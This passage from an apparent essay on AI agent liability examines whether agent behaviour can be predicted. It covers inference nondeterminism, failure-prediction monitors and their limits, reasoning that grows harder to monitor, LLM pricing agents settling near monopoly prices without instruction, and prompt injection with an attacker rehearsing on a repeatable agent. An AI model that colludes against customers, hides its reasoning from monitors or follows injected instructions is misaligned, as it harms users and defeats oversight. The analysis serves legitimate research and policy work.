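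She might still learn something from the case. Under Article 9, a court can require the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or complaints from earlier customers, in a form she can understand. Such disclosure comes closer to the answers that Kiener thinks people owe for harm they cause without fault. But the maker has to disclose only what is necessary and proportionate, and an insurer may settle the claim before she gets any explanation.

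If she had carelessly told the doctor that she had no allergies, a court could reduce her compensation under Article 13. The maker's conduct has no comparable effect on whether it must pay. It would owe her compensation if its engineers had shipped the agent knowing that it would delete her record, and also if they had tested it for a year and found nothing wrong, provided that someone could have discovered the defect.

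## Can learned behaviour be predicted?

Under both negligence law and the European development risks defence, a court asks what somebody could have found out in advance. For an AI agent, that depends on how well people can predict what it has learned to do. Engineers can now make a language model repeatable, though this slows it down somewhat, and they can estimate how often an agent will fail at a given kind of task. They are much worse at predicting which run will fail, and they can't tell a deployer what inputs its agent will receive next month.

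### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers.

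*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) starts its explanation with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The order of additions changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how many people are using the server, which no individual user can see. A common theory was that the order varies because the many processors on a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable moments, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were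 identical.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

This difference is harmless, but the same thing could happen when an agent is about to act. Suppose the maintenance agent's choice between deleting the clinic's folder and asking the technician first is nearly a tie. The number of other people using the same server that evening could then determine whether the agent deletes the records.

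Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For example, the usual software might split a list of 1,000 items into four groups of 250 when it has processors to spare. The new version always uses groups of 256, which leaves a last group of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the usual software, though the company had not tried hard to make the new version fast.

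The fix works only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers. In models that reason step by step, a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. A storage company that rents its model over the internet therefore depends on its supplier for repeatable answers, because the supplier can change the chips at any time.

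### A frozen network and a new folder name

Matthias worried about machines that keep learning while in use, a problem that an agent whose weights no longer change avoids. If the agent is also repeatable, the company can find out exactly what it does with any folder name by trying that name. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible names of 20 letters, and testing them all at a billion per second would take over 600 billion years.

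Ordinary programs have just as many possible inputs, but an engineer who can read a program's rules knows what it will do with names she has never tested. She can't read a neural network's weights this way. Tests still provide evidence, because similar inputs usually lead to similar outputs. But the Feynman test shows that a difference in rounding can change what a model writes, so a small change to a folder's name might too.

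### Forecasting failure with a second model

Zhou and colleagues use the name "Predictable AI" for research on predicting where a system will succeed, rather than on raising its average score. One of its main tools is the assessor, a separate model trained on records of the system's successes and failures. The assessor estimates the system's chance of success on a new task before the system runs.

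In an early example, researchers used versions of GPT-3 to tidy up messy data and rejected any request that the assessor gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2 per cent of all requests to 69.2 per cent of those that remained.

A more recent method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or quantitative reasoning it demands. An assessor uses these ratings to predict how well a particular model will do. Researchers tested this assessor on 15 models and compared it with two others, one that used a numerical summary of the question's words and one that was a language model trained to make such predictions.

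They measured two things. The first is how well an assessor ranks questions. If we take one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the assessor rated the correct one as more likely to succeed. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The second is the average gap between the forecast chance of success and the actual success rate. Zhou and colleagues give these averages:

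| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks | Gap, familiar tasks | Gap, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on 18 scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 3.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 4.3 points | 7.5 points |

Forecasts based on the 18 scales remain reliable on kinds of task that are new to the assessor. If it forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success on each of a large group of such questions, the model typically gets close to 90 per cent of them right. This is more useful than an overall failure rate because a deployer can tell which sorts of question are risky. However, the tested models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are now old, and they answered benchmark questions, which is simpler than working through a long job with tools.

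For long software tasks, the time a human expert would need is also a good guide to whether an agent will succeed. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as that time increases.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Several research groups have built monitors that watch an agent at work and predict whether it will fail. Many report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can be misleading, even though they seem high enough for deciding when to stop a job.

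They give an example of two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor could ignore the agent's work and give every attempt at the first task a 10 per cent risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90 per cent risk. Matching each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes makes 100 pairs. The predictor gives the failure a higher risk than the success in 81 pairs, a lower risk in one, and the same risk in 18, which count as half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish the attempts that will fail from those that will succeed within either task.

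Real evaluations have the same flaw, because they mostly compare attempts at different tasks. In two of the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons were of this kind. When they compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, most of the predictive power disappeared. In about 80,000 runs by agents using older Llama models, the AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. In about 67,000 runs by an agent using a newer model, it stayed at about 0.50 for the first twenty turns. They estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

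The storage company could still use forecasts of this kind. If it learned that jobs involving badly organised folders fail twenty times as often as others, it could require a person to approve those jobs.

Rare harms are harder to predict than most of the failures in these studies, which are unsuccessful attempts at a task, such as code that doesn't fix a bug. Suppose the maintenance agent again makes two wrongful deletions in 100,000 runs a year. A monitor that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the other runs would be far better than the early monitors in the study. It would still raise about 5,000 false alarms a year to catch one or two wrongful deletions. At two minutes each, checking the alarms would take about 170 hours a year. A company could afford that, but the person doing it might have stopped checking carefully long before a real deletion was flagged.

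### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to imply that nobody can work out what an agent will do, even given its full input. It concerns questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever deletes a file. If some programs have the behaviour and others don't, no general method can give the right answer for every program.

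No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. If one could, we could take any program, remove its ability to delete files, and add an instruction at the end that deletes one. The new program would delete a file exactly when the original program finishes, so running the checker on it would show whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

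Even a short program can be hard to predict. For example, a program could search through whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and delete a folder if it found one. The code would be easy to understand, but to know that it would never delete the folder, people had to prove the theorem, which took more than 350 years.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, a calculator with no access to the disk can't delete anything on it. Engineers can also build a checker that answers either "safe" or "not sure", if they accept that it will sometimes answer "not sure" for harmless programs.

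Rice's theorem also has little bearing on an agent that must stop after a fixed number of steps. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so an agent with a limit of 1,000 steps will either delete the folder within those steps or not. If the agent is repeatable, anyone who has its full input, including what its tools will return, can find out by running it. They could in principle check every input up to a given length, but that would take far too much computation. The theorem does not show that a particular agent is unpredictable.

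A better understanding of the model might reduce the work. One approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This is becoming less reliable, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's research on how its models work internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

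Such methods have so far had little success in predicting which run will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested simple statistical probes on the internal activity of an open model and found only a weak signal early in a run. More elaborate probes might do better, and sabotage might be easier to detect than an honest mistake.

### Predicting an agent by running a copy

If nobody can understand an agent's policy well enough to predict its actions, the only reliable method may be to run each job first with a copy of the agent on a copy of the disk. The copied agent needs the same weights, settings and input as the original.

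The agent's behaviour must also be repeatable. In the Feynman test, the most common answer appeared 78 times in 1,000, so the chance that two runs would match word for word was less than 8 per cent. Different words can still lead to the same act, but outcomes vary too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined two models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 40.6 per cent of the tasks, and the other did so for 34.8 per cent.

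If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *q*, and each run is independent, a copy and the original will have the same result with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

When *q* is 0.9, the chance that the rehearsal matches the real run is 0.82, so a rehearsal would mislead the company almost one time in five. Rehearsal is useless against rare random failures. If the maintenance agent wrongly deletes something in one run in 50,000, purely by chance, the risk in the real run is still one in 50,000 after a clean rehearsal. Rehearsing every run would catch every wrongful deletion only if each real run repeated what the copy did.

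However, the company could run the agent only once, on the copy, have someone check which folders are missing, and then use an ordinary script to delete the same folders from the real disk. The agent's choice would be known before it had any effect, so nobody would need to predict it. Whoever checked the folders would have the knowledge and control that philosophers require for responsibility, provided they could tell which folders mattered.

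Running a copy of the agent first to predict its behaviour works for deleting files, because the deletion can usually be delayed by an hour. It doesn't work for an agent that negotiates with a supplier, because the copy would have to contact the real supplier to get the supplier's reply.

### Behaviour in situations nobody tested

To predict an agent in use, a deployer has to foresee the situations it will meet and what it will do in them. Developers try to make the second part easier through alignment training, which is meant to give a model reliable values and habits. If this worked perfectly, a deployer could rely on the agent to protect a client's only records even in a situation nobody had tested, as she might rely on a conscientious employee.

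Developers can't yet predict learned behaviour that well. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For instance, a model might learn to ask before deleting a database when a programmer is giving the orders, but delete one without asking when a technician requests more disk space. A developer that tested only the first situation would be too confident that the model would ask in the second.

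Some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training Claude on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved Claude's behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective.

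Two models with the same final training may behave differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A deployer who knew every example in the final stage of training would therefore still lack information she needed to predict the model's behaviour in a new situation.

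Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes models' character traits as "liable to change unexpectedly" and their source as poorly understood. Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers now understand more about what shapes these traits, but not enough to promise a deployer how an agent will behave in every situation.

### Who holds the prediction

The technician could try to predict the agent's mistakes himself, but people are bad at this. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged an AI system as if it were human. When it failed at something they found easy, they stopped trusting it, and when it succeeded at something they found hard, they trusted it too much. The average squared error of their forecasts was about 0.25, no better than if they had said "50 per cent" every time.

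An agent could also estimate its own chance of success. The GPT-3 models did this slightly better than the separate assessor, but they had to do the task first. Zhou and colleagues add that later training on human preferences can make a model's confidence a much worse guide to whether it is right.

The developer has the most information. It knows how the model was trained, it sees failures from many customers, and it can inspect the model's internal activity. A deployer can inspect that activity only if the model's weights are public. Most deployers have their own logs and whatever the developer chooses to tell them, and users often have only what appears on their screens.

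Suppose a developer builds a monitor that reliably detects when its agent is about to delete something important, but doesn't connect it to the version it sells. If the agent then deletes the clinic's records, the developer can't credibly say that nobody could have known. The storage company can still say that it couldn't have predicted the deletion. Whether an act was predictable, and so whether someone can use its unpredictability as an excuse, therefore depends on who was trying to predict it.

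The company's excuse would be weaker if it had never asked what warnings were available, since a reasonable deployer could refuse to buy the agent without them.

Even an accurate warning can come too late for a person to act on. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a monitor would have had to stop the agent automatically. Responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever decided when the monitor should stop the agent.

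### What a fully foreseeable agent would lose

A company could avoid many of these problems by using only agents whose every act it can foresee. The simplest way is to give the agent a fixed rule, but that does not make its mistakes predictable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system that sends customers' complaints to one of five departments. If it sends every complaint to the fourth department, anyone can predict what it will do. But it will be right only 15 per cent of the time, and someone has to sort the complaints properly to find out which ones it has misdirected.

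Zhou and colleagues put the predictability of this system's successes and failures at 0.70, meaning that the best possible forecaster would be right 70 per cent of the time. This must be too low, because the system fails 85 per cent of the time and someone who always forecast failure would be right that often, although such forecasts would not help the customers.

Another way is to refuse any job whose outcome is uncertain. With the GPT-3 models, a very low threshold removed many failures and few correct answers. A higher threshold would remove more of both. Stopping jobs halfway has a similar drawback. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite research in which a monitor predicted failure well but made an agent less successful, because it interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

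Sometimes it's worth giving up some performance for predictability. In a competition in which AI agents had to navigate a virtual environment, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru might be preferable. That would be sensible if a failure would be serious and a person can take over the tasks on which Juohmaru is likely to fail.

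But an agent that does only what its deployer has foreseen would be of little use for most of the work people want to delegate. To know in advance which files the maintenance agent will delete, the technician would have to go through the files himself, and then he could delete them without the agent. Predictable rules can also do more damage than learned ones, as in the earlier comparison of two maintenance agents.

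Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting results instead of acts. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't need to know when it will brake or change lanes, only whether it will arrive safely. That is easier to predict, though another driver's sudden swerve can make the prediction wrong. In the same way, if the storage company keeps deleted folders for 30 days and gives the agent no way to empty the bin, the company can predict that the agent won't permanently destroy any file in that time, without knowing which folders it will delete. The agent remains almost as useful, though it frees the disk space 30 days later.

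No such safeguard exists for irreversible acts, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong address. For those, the company must either have someone approve each message, which takes time, or accept that it can't predict every mistake.

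## Does predictability survive when agents interact?

A deployer may predict its own agent perfectly and still be surprised by what happens when that agent interacts with another firm's. Suppose again that the storage company's maintenance agent has a published rule to delete every folder whose name begins with "old". The dental clinic uses another firm's filing agent, which has a published rule to put "old" in front of a folder's name if nobody has opened the folder for six months. Many patients see their dentist once a year, so between visits the filing agent renames their folders and the maintenance agent deletes them. Anyone who read both rules could have predicted this, but each firm had a reason to read only its own.

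This is an example of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a group of interacting agents that none of their separate policies describes. If it is common, harms could surprise deployers even when every agent is predictable given its input.

### The $23 million book

The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes a real case from 2011. A researcher in his laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the two new copies for a week and found that once a day one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

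Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its good reputation to attract a buyer. If somebody ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy it from profnath, so it needed to charge a good deal more.

His figures are consistent with the reported prices. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists bordeebook's first-day price as $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times profnath's. Applying each rule twice from there gives $3,536,675.16. Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the next day, a difference of 41 cents, as expected from rounding the multipliers.

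A full cycle multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so they rose by almost 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days. Nobody recorded where the climb began, but if bordeebook's copy had started at $100, its price would have gone up like this:

| Day | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 50 | $14.6 million |
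| 52 | $23.4 million |

The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's dropped to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed the price, but perhaps not what was causing it. According to RealClearMarkets' *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), a new copy cost $976.98 the following Monday, and Eisen thought the price was climbing again.

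Testing either program alone would not have revealed the runaway prices. Against a seller who always charges $100, profnath's program charges $99.83 and bordeebook's charges $127.06, and both stay there. Two copies of profnath's program would lower each other's prices by about a third of one per cent a day. Prices keep rising only if the product of the two programs' multipliers is greater than 1, which depends on the pair. Each program was repeatable, and anyone who knew its rule and the other seller's price could predict its next price to the cent. But neither seller could predict its own prices a month ahead, because they depended on what the other program would charge.

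### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Programs that learn can produce a less noticeable result, in which prices settle somewhat too high. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors demonstrated this with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is. Their programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually returned to the higher price. But Q-learning needs long and costly training, so it was unclear whether real sellers would use it.

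Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave the same job to language models, which need no such training. Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

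In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment 21 times with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The table compares the last 50 rounds with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single round, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Each unit cost 1 to produce.

| | Competitive | GPT-5.2 agents | Monopoly |
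|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Average profit per firm | 22.29 | 27.19 | 33.75 |

The average price was therefore about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Earlier runs with GPT-4 help explain why. Fish and colleagues went back to particular rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by a similar amount. Agents whose instructions stressed profitability also charged more than agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more units, but they charged less when facing those agents than when facing each other. So to predict an agent's prices, someone would need to know its opponent's instructions as well as its own.

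*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up charging close to cost in that market. Language-model agents could keep prices high against agents of the same kind if they chose one price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. Agents that saw only summaries of past results and updated their pricing plans every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly charged slightly less, and both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit of such an agent has to cover more than its prompt and model.

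There is also evidence from real markets, though it concerns simpler software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Where two stations competed, their margins rose by 28 per cent, but only if both had adopted the software.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of interaction as neatly as the book does, because language models are partly random and hard to predict even when they act alone. But the high prices appeared in run after run, so a seller would have expected them if it had tested two such agents against each other, though not if it had only read the instructions it gave its agent.

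### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues call the book's price "amusing and fortunately harmless", but their report is about cases that could cause harm. It divides the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

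Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. In collusion, the reverse problem, agents cooperate when other people need them to compete. The pricing agents colluded in this way.

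Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulty making commitments and earning trust, emergent agency, and weak security. The book is an example of destabilising dynamics, in which each system's response provokes a stronger one from the other. Automated trading contributed to a much costlier example in May 2010, when a "flash crash" briefly wiped about $1 trillion off American shares.

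Some of these conditions would remain even if every agent were predictable. Information is unequal whenever one firm doesn't know another's policy, however simple that policy is. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

### The observer and the deployer

Someone who knew every agent's policy could compute what the agents would do together. For the booksellers, this meant multiplying two numbers. Learned policies are too complicated for that, but an observer with copies of all the agents could run them against each other, as Fish and colleagues did.

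The work grows quickly with the number of agents. A marketplace with 1,000 different pricing programs has 499,500 pairs to test and about 166 million groups of three. The observer would also have to simulate the customers. And companies may refuse to hand over their policies, sometimes for a good reason. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might see doing so as a way of colluding. Competitors that shared their policies to prevent surprises could also use them to keep prices high, so the observer should be someone who doesn't compete with them.

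But the observer doesn't always need the policies. Eisen worked out both sellers' pricing rules from a few days of public prices, without access to either program. A marketplace operator sees every price as it changes and could flag any that had doubled in a week.

A deployer that knows only its own agent's policy can't compute the joint result, but it can limit what its agent contributes. If profnath's program had never charged more than $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12. One line of code in either program would have prevented the spiral, and its author wouldn't have needed to know that the other program existed. Similarly, keeping deleted folders for 30 days would protect the clinic from the filing agent.

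Such limits do little against collusion. Fish and colleagues told their agents that no customer would pay more than about 2.3 times the monopoly price, and the agents settled on prices far below that. Any plausible ceiling that ruled out a price of 1.79 would also stop an honest seller from raising its price when its costs rose. The deployer also has no incentive to look for collusion, because it profits from the higher prices its customers pay.

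### Whose job it is to watch

According to Reid and colleagues, who can act depends on who governs the agents. If one company runs them all, it can test and stop the whole system. If several companies' agents meet in a marketplace, the marketplace operator can require sellers to monitor their agents, watch for prices that move together, and suspend the agents involved. The open internet has no operator, so any control depends on companies voluntarily adopting common standards.

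A marketplace's ability to monitor its sellers doesn't by itself create a duty to do so. The common law seldom requires anyone to protect strangers from harm that other people cause. But a marketplace invites the sellers in, writes their terms and usually takes a share of each sale, so it owes its customers at least an account of what it watches for. It seems fair to demand this for runaway prices, which are easy to detect. It would be harsh to blame a marketplace for missing collusion, since sellers' prices may match only because they face the same costs.

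Legislators can impose a duty to watch, and financial regulators already have. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. These pauses work without anyone having to predict the next crash or know what any trading program will do.

Competition authorities watch for collusion, but American law against price-fixing applies only if competitors have made an agreement. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, explained the department's approach to AI in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, and that "The model did it" is only "the beginning of the next question". His main example was RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using their competitors'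 private data. The company settled in November 2025 and accepted, among other things, a court-appointed monitor to act as observer.

However, the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no private data about each other and only watched each other's prices, which any shop may do. Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant might ask a language model whether it would collude, receive a firm assurance that it wouldn't, and use it in good faith. If several merchants did this, customers could pay close to the monopoly price even though nobody had agreed to anything. Lawyers faced this problem long before AI, because human sellers can also learn to follow each other's prices without speaking, but software may make it more common.

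### Tracing a harm through several companies' agents

Lawyers have mostly concentrated on a different problem, which is finding out what happened. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan considers an agent built by company X that passes work to an agent built by company Y, which calls another built by company Z. No human chose the combination. She argues that three familiar doctrines struggle with this:

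- The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts, whereas here an agent selects them during the job.
- Employers' liability requires a principal who authorised the work, and a deployer may not even know which agents did it.
- Joint liability requires evidence of what each party contributed, and most systems keep no record of what passes between agents.

California's AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but Srinivasan notes that it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay. She proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, since a log is of little use if nobody can connect the agent to a company. Finally, legislators should decide how to divide liability between companies whose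 agents combined without human approval. They could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

Reid and colleagues suggest that each company could keep and sign its own logs, which investigators could join together through a shared identity system. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts use the log of an agent's interactions to find where it departed from what its user had authorised, and attach liability at that point.

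These proposals would help in the travel-booking case, where a log would show that the departure airport was missing. They would have helped much less in the booksellers' case, where the complete record was public, Eisen reconstructed every step, and neither program did anything its owner hadn't authorised. A log can show what each agent did without showing that any of them did something wrong. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that when an agent has picked up its strategies from thousands of others on a shared platform, the harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

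*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a group without singling out an employee. That requires a group with its own money, and two strangers selling the same book don't form such a group. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes making an agent a defendant if nobody can find its owner, much as maritime law allows a court to seize and sell a ship. This could provide money for victims, but when two agents cause harm together, a court would still have to decide which was at fault, as it does when two ships collide.

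### Joint and several liability

Srinivasan's other options include joint and several liability, an old rule for cases where several parties are liable for one harm that a court can't divide between them. Suppose the clinic loses $100,000 because of the two published rules, and a court finds the storage company 60 per cent at fault and the filing agent's maker 40 per cent. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, so if the maker is bankrupt, the clinic gets $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the whole $100,000 from the storage company, which may then try to recover $40,000 from the maker. The other defendants, rather than the victim, then bear the risk that one party can't pay or can't be found.

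Joint and several liability is attractive where agents from many companies interact, because some of those companies will be small, foreign or hard to identify. It can also be severe on a defendant who is barely at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which a rich defendant is 1 per cent at fault, a poor defendant 98 per cent and the victim 1 per cent. The victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. To avoid such results, some American states apply the rule only to defendants with about half the fault or more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A 2026 Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems instead divides liability between developers and deployers according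 to their shares of the fault.

The rule only determines who pays among parties who are already liable. If neither company was careless and strict liability doesn't apply, the clinic gets nothing from it. Causation should be fairly easy to prove, because the clinic would still have its records if either agent had followed a different rule. Each was therefore a necessary cause of the loss, unlike in the clemency case, where neither refusal made a difference given the other. It is harder to establish whether either company should have foreseen what the other's agent might do.

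### Once everyone has heard of it

Defendants will find this excuse harder to use as cases accumulate, because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. In 2011, a bookseller could perhaps say that nobody had imagined two pricing programs driving each other's prices into the millions, but newspapers around the world then reported the story. A company that now lets a program copy a rival's prices without a ceiling is taking a known risk that one line of code would remove, and it can't use its ignorance of the rival's multiplier as an excuse.

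The same reply applies to language models. Fish and colleagues first published their results in January 2024, and anyone who lets a language model set prices today can read about them. Merchants who did so in good faith before that date have a better excuse than those who start now. On this view, joining a marketplace full of agents is like driving on a busy road. No driver can predict what all the others will do, but everyone knows that collisions happen, and the law expects drivers to keep a safe distance.

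This reply is strong for patterns people have already documented, such as price spirals and misread handoffs. It is weaker if the only warning was that agents sometimes interact badly, which is too vague for anyone to know what precaution to take. The storage company might fairly say that no one had ever reported a filing agent and a deletion agent combining this way. But it should have known that other people's software renames folders, and it had an easy way to undo a mistaken deletion.

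Foresight also does less good when the harm is profitable. A seller that reads that its pricing agent will probably keep prices high can no longer plead ignorance, but it has also learned that the agent will make it money. If competition law doesn't forbid what the agents do, the seller can keep using its agent even when it predicts the result perfectly.

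## Does predictability survive manipulation?

The two booksellers' programs drove prices into the millions without anyone intending it. A saboteur can deliberately search for an input that will make an agent cause harm. Suppose the storage company's maintenance agent again follows a published rule to delete every folder whose name begins with "old". A receptionist whom the dental clinic is about to dismiss has permission to rename folders but not to delete them. She adds "old" to the start of the patient records folder's name, and that evening the agent deletes the folder.

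The agent was predictable given the input, and it did what its manual said it would. The company still couldn't have predicted the deletion, because it knew nothing about the receptionist or her grievance. If she had chosen the name innocently, the company could at least have estimated how often clients pick such names. But she chose it because she knew what the agent would do with it. A year without a wrongful deletion is therefore poor evidence of what will happen when somebody tries to cause one.

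Computer scientists call an input adversarial if someone has chosen it to make a system go wrong. The classic examples are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice that make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. For AI agents, the main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a webpage, email or shared document, to make the agent serve someone other than its user. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Claude Opus 4.5.

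A human assistant who opens a letter telling her to pay a stranger £5,000 knows that the order didn't come from her employer. A language model receives its user's orders and the letter's contents as one series of tokens. *Agents of Chaos* therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug. Training can make a model much better at telling orders from other text but doesn't guarantee that the model will always succeed.

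### How a fixed response helps an attacker

An attacker who can get a copy of a repeatable agent can test inputs in private until one works. He then knows that it will work the first time on the real agent if the rest of the input is the same. It may also work against every other company that runs the agent.

Suppose instead that the agent is partly random and an attack works on one try in ten, while each failed try has a 50 per cent chance of alerting the company. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone notices is

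0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

Against the repeatable agent, his chance after a successful rehearsal is close to 1.

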